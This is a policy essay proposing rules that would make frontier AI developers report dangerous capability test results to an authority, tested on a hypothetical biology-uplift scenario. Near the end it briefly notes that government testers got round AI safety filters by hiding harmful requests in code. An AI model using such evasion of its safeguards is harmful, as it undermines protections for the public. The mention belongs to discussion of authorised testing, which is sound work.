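Outsiders also seem to trade on hidden news. *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Mitts and Talley, 2019) examines put options, which gain value when a share price falls. It compares about 50 data breaches at listed companies with more than 3,000 observations of similar companies that had announced no breach. In the two months before the news, the breached companies had 1.4 to 2.1 times as many outstanding put options (a difference of 0.36 to 0.75 log points, assuming natural logarithms). Trading volume was 1.7 to 3.6 times as high, though not all of these volume estimates were statistically significant.

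Mitts and Talley couldn't see who was trading. It could have been the hackers, employees, or investors who had found a security flaw themselves. In 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters bet against the maker of a pacemaker after a security company told the firm about a flaw in the device. When Muddy Waters published the flaw, the share price fell by about 8%. Mitts and Talley think this kind of trading is largely legal, because the investors owed the company no duty and told the market the truth. A study of 258 breaches from 2011 to 2016 did identify insiders. Those who sold outside a regular trading pattern avoided significant losses, according to Mondaq's *Data Regarding Insider Trading Ahead of Cyber Breach Announcements*.

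These studies support faster disclosure to investors, but they add little to the case for telling a safety authority. A company could prevent most insider gains by banning its staff from trading until it published the news. In AI, the ban would also have to cover evaluators, contractors and cloud providers, who may know about a test result weeks before the public does and may want to buy shares, as insiders did in the copper mine case.

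### Breaches that nobody announced

All of this evidence leaves out companies that concealed something successfully. The GM and DuPont cases are well documented because somebody found out what the companies had hidden, and researchers can usually study a data breach only after the company has announced it.

*The Dark Web and Capital Markets* (Brau, Itkonen and colleagues, 2025) tried to estimate how many data breaches never become public. Criminals often advertise stolen company data on hidden websites, so the researchers tracked these offers for New York Stock Exchange companies from 2020 to early 2025. For 215 breaches that became public, the offers rose sharply and peaked three to four months before the news. The researchers then looked for similar surges that no announcement had followed. They found these "shadow breaches" about as often as disclosed ones, and the companies' shares tended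 to fall afterwards.

If every shadow breach were real, companies would have announced only about half of their breaches. The true share is uncertain because some sellers advertise data that is old or invented. Many companies may also not have known they had been breached. Those that said they monitored the hidden websites were more likely to disclose a breach, so some of the silence was probably due to ignorance rather than concealment.

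The delays are easier to compare for one attack, in which hackers used a flaw in a file-transfer program called MOVEit to take data belonging to 30 of the companies at the same time. The first company to disclose the theft did so four to five months later, and the largest group took more than a year. Some may have learned late that they were affected, but that is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

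An AI authority would find it much harder to make this kind of estimate, because a hidden test result leaves no such traces.

### When telling people helps

Even when a law makes companies disclose, the benefits can be small. In the 2000s, most American states adopted laws that require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission to compare states before and after they adopted such laws, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* reported that an early draft had found no statistically significant effect, so the result evidently depends on the data and the method.

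Disclosure had a much larger effect on software companies. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) studied how quickly companies fixed security flaws before and after the flaws became public. Disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. For example, it would have raised a 2% chance of a fix on a particular day to almost 5%.

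The difference probably comes from what the recipients could do. Someone who gets a letter about stolen data can watch for fraud but can't get the data back, and many people ignore the letter. A software company can fix the flaw, and once the flaw is published, its customers know if it hasn't. Members of the public who learn of a dangerous AI capability are in much the same position as the person with the letter. The benefits of reporting therefore depend heavily on whether the authority that receives a report has the staff and legal power to act on it. If it could only file the report away, the effect might be closer to the 6% for data-breach letters than to the doubling for software flaws.

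### The comparison with tobacco and oil

Before California passed SB 53, its governor asked a group of academics for advice on regulating AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws some of its lessons from companies that misled the public about cigarettes and climate change.

Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Oil companies also knew about global warming early. A 1968 report for their trade association warned of melting ice caps and rising seas, and ExxonMobil's researchers later made projections that were 63% to 83% accurate.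 In public, the company called such projections speculative.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments need to see companies' internal research and have outsiders check it. They say they aren't accusing AI companies of the same motives. Some readers of their draft objected that AI companies are much more open, since they publish safety frameworks and test results and invite outsiders to attack their models.

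Publishing a lot doesn't rule out concealment. In 2004 and 2005, DuPont sent the EPA 41 boxes of documents about PFOA, most of which the agency already had. DuPont had reported a great deal over the years but left out some of the most important findings.

A bigger weakness of the comparison is that these cases are better evidence about lobbying than about missing information. Independent scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, and academic climate projections agreed with the oil companies' own. Governments could have acted on this public evidence, but for a long time they chose not to. Access to the companies' files might have weakened their campaigns to cast doubt on the science, but it is hard to say how much sooner the laws would have changed.

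Outsiders can't test an unreleased model, because it exists only on its developer's computers. This makes the case for reporting stronger in AI than it was for cigarettes, since any doctor could study smokers. DuPont's blood tests are a closer parallel than tobacco, because only DuPont had the results.

### OpenAI's 2023 intrusion and the unreleased model

Few cases of concealment in AI are documented, and the clearest concerns a theft, not a capability. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from staff discussions, as Metz (2024) reported in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI. The news came out 15 months later,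 in July 2024.

The executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken no data about customers or partners, and because they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may well have been right, and no harm is known to have followed. But the FBI was much better placed than OpenAI to find out whom the hacker worked for. SB 53 wouldn't have required a report even if it had been in force, because the hacker took no model weights and injured nobody.

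There seems to be no public case of a frontier developer hiding a test result that showed a dangerous capability. Anthropic's public estimate in August 2026 comes closest, but Anthropic gave METR the fuller version. The lack of public cases could mean that developers have been honest, or that nobody has discovered the concealment. The GM and DuPont cases do not show that AI companies are hiding something now.

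Silence about an unreleased model also does harm differently from silence about a faulty car. Two million cars with GM's switch were already on the road, so each month of delay exposed more drivers to it. A model that only a developer's staff can use may hurt nobody for months, and the developer may fix its safeguards before release, so most delays might do no harm. Most of the danger comes from the few cases where someone steals the model, staff misuse it, or the company releases it too early. In those cases, an authority that knew nothing would have had no chance to prepare.

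The chemicals law fits this situation better than the car law. It covers companies that make or process a chemical as well as those that sell it, and DuPont was using PFOA inside its own plant. Its duty to report also doesn't depend on the company deciding that the danger is real. Even so, the blood tests came out only after people who had drunk the water sued. If a model has never been released, there are no injured people to sue and no lawyer like Bilott to demand the files. The authority would have to rely on employees who came forward, or have the power to inspect the developer's records.

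## Proposed reporting rules, tested on one scenario

No American or European law yet requires a developer to promptly report that an unreleased model has crossed a capability threshold. Several proposals would come closer, but they differ in what triggers the duty to report, who receives the report and how long the developer has to submit it. Applying the proposals to the same test result shows how much these differences matter.

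### What would trigger a report

Discussions of reporting rules usually start with two papers from 2024. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and colleagues argued that developers should report safety-critical information to government, other companies and outside experts. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposed a clearinghouse that would receive early warnings of dangerous capabilities and pass them to agencies able to prepare defences.

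The United States seemed to be moving in this direction at the time. A 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that covered tests of whether a model could help non-experts develop weapons, according to Campus Technology's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes Mandatory Reporting Requirement for AI, Cloud Providers* (2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, while the rule was still a proposal. The order also had a serious gap. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that it never required companies to run particular tests or to report that a capability had emerged. Congress hasn't created a clearinghouse either, though Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily did something similar when they told officials about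 the encryption weaknesses.

The proposal closest to securities law comes from Strauss and colleagues, who prefer materiality to capability thresholds. Their new Form 8-K item would require listed companies to report any AI failure or change that meaningfully affected their operations, customers, compliance or finances. They model the item on the four-day rule for cyberattacks and would leave enforcement to the SEC, but they don't propose a procedure for delaying a filing.

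In Congress, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 has sponsors from both parties. It largely copies California's list of critical safety incidents, but theft of a model's weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill's list doesn't include worrying test results. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Developers would have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in an earlier draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis of the bill. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* gives the usual maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day.

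The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, does cover dangerous capabilities. Developers would have to report them to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them, and the department would have to tell congressional leaders and committee chairs about the most serious cases within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would consult developers and other experts, then decide which models the law covered and set the reporting thresholds. Developers would also have to send updates, as companies do when they amend a Form 8-K. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* puts the penalty at up to $2 million per violation, with each further day counting as a separate offence.

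Moran also sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act with the Democrat Ted Lieu. The bill would require incident reports and let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

These bills will lapse if they haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress and have promised to make AI a priority. However, a Columbia professor expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation they passed (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

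Other proposals rely on routine reports or on outsiders who can see the evidence. Charnock and colleagues list what developers should disclose about models they use internally, including sudden jumps in ability, how long the models work without human direction, and how many employees can use them. For benchmark scores, they suggest a report at each major update of an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Their paper is guidance, so it has no penalties.

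Barnett wants governments to require reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of AI chips. He also suggests inspectors who work permanently at the developer, as they do at American nuclear plants. He doesn't propose a deadline or a penalty.

Anthropic's chief executive set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. They would publicly disclose serious incidents, and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators working inside each company would have roughly the access employees have. The government could block a release or even internal use. Stanton's summary doesn't mention a deadline for reporting a test result.

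### One biology result, from April to June

Suppose a large developer, listed in New York, finishes training a model on March 24, 2027, and its staff start using it for research the same day. The developer then goes through these steps:

- **Day 0 (Wednesday, April 7):** In a biology uplift trial, seven of twenty novices finish a harmless stand-in task with the model's help, and three of twenty finish without it. The gap could easily be luck, but the developer can no longer rule out that the model has crossed its biology threshold.
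- **Day 9 (Friday, April 16):** In a repeat with eighty new people, 18 of the forty with the model finish and six of the forty without it do. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time.
- **Day 30 (Friday, May 7):** The company's leaders determine that the model has crossed the threshold.
- **Day 75 (Monday, June 21):** The company releases the model with extra safeguards.

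One rule in the table combines the parts of securities law that seem most useful. Under this rule, when a result leaves the developer unable to rule out a crossing, the developer has seven days to send an authority a short confidential report. It must determine whether the threshold has been crossed without unreasonable delay, and within 30 days of the result at the latest. It then has four business days to publish a brief notice naming the threshold and the developer's precautions, but not the method. In the meantime, it can't make misleading statements about the model.

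| Proposal | When an authority learns | When the public learns | If the repeat trial clears the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K item (Strauss and colleagues) | With the public | Day 36 if the determination has a material effect on the business, otherwise perhaps never | Nobody hears of it |
| Internal-model reports (Charnock and colleagues) | Day 76, on a 90-day schedule | In a later summary | Perhaps a line in the day 76 report |
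| Capability reports (Barnett) | No deadline, though a resident inspector could know on day 0 | No public report proposed | An inspector could see both trials |
| Amodei's principles | When the government tests the model, while embedded evaluators could know on day 0 | Only if there is a serious incident | Evaluators could see both trials |
| FRONTIER Act | No incident to report | No incident to report | No incident to report |
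| AI Incident Reporting Act | Day 7, 16 or 37 | Reports are confidential | Possible false alarm on day 7 |
| Combined rule | Day 7, with an update after day 9 | Day 36 | The authority gets a warning on day 7 and a correction after day 9 |

Under the Form 8-K item, the developer could argue on May 7 that the determination had not affected its business, because it had no customers for the model and still planned to release it. If the new safeguards were expensive enough to count as a material effect, the filing would be due on May 13.

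A routine report can miss the whole episode. If the developer reported on the model when staff began using it on March 24, the next report would be due on June 22, one day after release. The risk assessment in Amodei's principles would also have come too early, two weeks before the first trial. His embedded evaluators would do much better if they were free to tell the government what they saw.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help develop later ones. A 60-day wait from March 24 would have lasted until May 23, so the developer would have had its determination before using the model for that research. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is now trying would have ended on April 7, the day of the first trial.

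Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the report could be due on any of three dates, depending on what counts as discovering a dangerous capability. It would be due on April 14 if the first trial was enough, April 23 if the repeat was needed, and May 14 if the developer could wait for its own determination. The Commerce Department would have to settle this when it set the thresholds. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a possible government-run AI project, recommends setting the threshold for reporting a capability well below the level at which the danger becomes unacceptable. The same margin would help here because it would bring the first trial within the rule.

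The bill's daily penalties would also be much larger than California's. If the report was due on April 14 and the developer disclosed nothing until release, the developer would be 68 days late and could owe up to $136 million. With a one-in-five chance of being caught, its maximum expected penalty would be about $27 million, compared with $200,000 for a single violation in California. Even the larger penalty might not deter a company that expected to lose $360 million by reporting.

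### If the first result was wrong

Suppose that in the repeat trial on April 16, seven of the forty people with the model finish the task, as do six of the forty without it. Staff also discover that three of the original seven had laboratory experience they hadn't mentioned. The model probably gives novices little help after all.

Under the combined rule, officials would have spent two days considering a danger that wasn't there. If the law had instead required the developer to publish the first result within four business days, the public would have heard on April 13 that a model might help make biological weapons, and three days later that it probably couldn't. The company's shares might have fallen, some people would have missed the correction, and hardly anyone could have used the warning to protect themselves. Reporting to an authority first avoids most of this harm.

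Even under this rule, if the Commerce Department received a report on April 14 and considered it one of the most serious, it might have to tell congressional leaders by April 16, the day the repeat trial cleared the model. A better rule would let the department wait for a repeat trial already under way, unless the danger was urgent.

A ten-day limit would have prevented the false alarm in this example, because the developer would have had the second result by then. But repeat trials often take longer than planned, and a company could easily find reasons to extend one. A seven-day limit seems better if the form makes it easy to mark a result as preliminary and withdraw it later.

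The larger risk is that officials overreact. If they had ordered the company on April 14 to stop using the model, they would have interrupted its research needlessly. According to Stanton, Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a well-defined process so that they aren't arbitrary or secret. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Officials could at least make any order based on a preliminary result expire quickly, so that they would have to look at new evidence before renewing it.

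### Which borrowed parts do the work

The combined rule depends most on the confidential report. Without it, the authority would learn of the danger 29 days later, on May 13, when everyone else does. Officials could use those 29 days to arrange their own tests or ask companies that make synthetic DNA to check orders more carefully. The report can be short because it is meant to start a discussion in which officials can ask for the data they need.

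The duty to decide without delay mostly protects the public. If the developer could leave the question open, it could release the model on June 21 while describing its tests as inconclusive. The authority would know about the tests, but nobody else could ask why the authority had allowed the release. Publishing by May 13 would give outside experts 39 days to question the safeguards before anyone could use the model.

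A ban on half-truths matters in the period between the report and the notice. Without one, the developer could truthfully announce on April 20 that all its released models were comfortably below the biology threshold. The combined rule would cover statements to customers and officials as well as investors, and it wouldn't require anyone to show a loss.

The other main parts of securities law don't transfer well to AI. Measuring importance by the effect on a company's business would exclude almost everything in the scenario. Telling everyone at the same time is fair to people who trade shares, but an AI developer would have to either warn the authority too late or publish uncertain or dangerous details too early. Starting the reporting period only when the company makes a determination would have delayed the warning to the authority by a month.

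### Who could assess the reports

An authority that received these reports would need experts to judge them. If twelve developers each sent one report a month and each report took five working days to review, the work would take about 720 days a year, or three to four full-time experts. If four out of five reports were false alarms, each real finding would take 25 days of work. That effort is small compared with the possible damage, but the experts would have to understand biology, hacking and AI research, and some would need security clearances.

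The most obvious agency to handle these reports is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its staff can already do some of the work. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI let testers from CAISI and its British counterpart examine unreleased versions of their safety filters. The testers found several ways around the filters, including hiding harmful requests in code, and the companies used the results to strengthen them. But both companies invited the testers in, and a reporting law would also have to work for companies that wouldn't.

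OpenAI's proposal for federal AI policy relies on a strengthened CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of that proposal, objects that the proposal lists obligations that actually have to be met in sequence, and doesn't state their prerequisites. A reporting law also depends on steps being taken in the right order. Congress should fund the experts before the first reports arrive, because developers will soon learn whether anyone reads the reports.

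The FRONTIER Act would spread the work by licensing independent organisations to assess developers. As with company auditors, assessors who depend on developers for business may hesitate to criticise them. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether the assessors were still independent.

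Reports also have to reach the right officials quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, which carries urgent intelligence warnings to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Most capability findings aren't that urgent, but the theft of a model that could help make a pathogen would be.

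### Leaks and self-incrimination

A government office that held every developer's most dangerous findings would attract spies and thieves. The first report should therefore state the danger, summarize the evidence and name a contact, but omit the steps that the novices completed. Officials who needed those steps could read them at the company's offices. Limiting the number of recipients would also reduce this risk, which is another reason not to send every early warning to Congress.

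Companies will also worry that a report could become evidence against them. American companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, though individual employees do. If the model later helped someone commit an attack, the victims' lawyers would want to use the report to show that the developer knew of the danger on April 7.

According to PolicyRisk, the AI Incident Reporting Act would keep reports from the public and ensure that filing one didn't waive a company's other legal protections. The Commerce Department could still use the reports to respond to risks and enforce the law. That seems a reasonable compromise. If companies also got immunity for whatever they reported, a developer could report that a model was dangerous and then release it without being liable for the harm. Amodei also opposes such immunity. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier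 Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation.

A law could protect the act of reporting without protecting what the company did next. For example, it could bar anyone from using an early report as proof that the model was dangerous, but allow it as proof that the company lied about its test results to investors or officials. The law would not protect the underlying test data, so victims could still seek it in court.

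### Testing less so as to find less

The hardest problem is that a developer can avoid a duty to report findings by not looking for them. After the ambiguous trial on April 7, it could cancel the repeat trial. It could also replace uplift trials with written questions, or stop testing internal models.

The evidence that companies would do this is indirect. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found that its oversight system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Safety problems persisted although formal procedures were in order. An AI developer might similarly run every test its framework requires and avoid other tests that are more likely to produce unwelcome results.

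Lawmakers could require tests at fixed points. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes something similar inside a government-run project, where technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, after set increases in effective compute, and whenever a model showed an ability listed in advance. If a law required a biology trial at such points, a developer that skipped it would break the law even if nobody knew what the trial would have found. But required tests go out of date, and a company can follow the instructions without trying hard to get the best performance from its model, though outside testers would have less reason to hold back.

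The courts could help as well. Kierans and colleagues discuss a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat negligent for lacking a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one. The court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the cargo it could have saved. A developer that skipped a cheap and informative test might likewise be negligent, even if its rivals skipped it too. A negligence claim would only help after someone had been harmed and had traced the harm to the model, and tracing it may be impossible with a pathogen.

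The best remedy is probably to require a developer to report whenever it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Cancelling the repeat trial on April 16 then wouldn't end the duty to report. The developer would still have to report the first result by April 14, and it could clear the model only by running a better test. A developer that had never tested the model's biology skills would have to report that too, unless it could show that the model was clearly too weak to be dangerous. Officials would need to check such claims occasionally with their own tests, since a company could still rule out a danger with a test designed to miss it.
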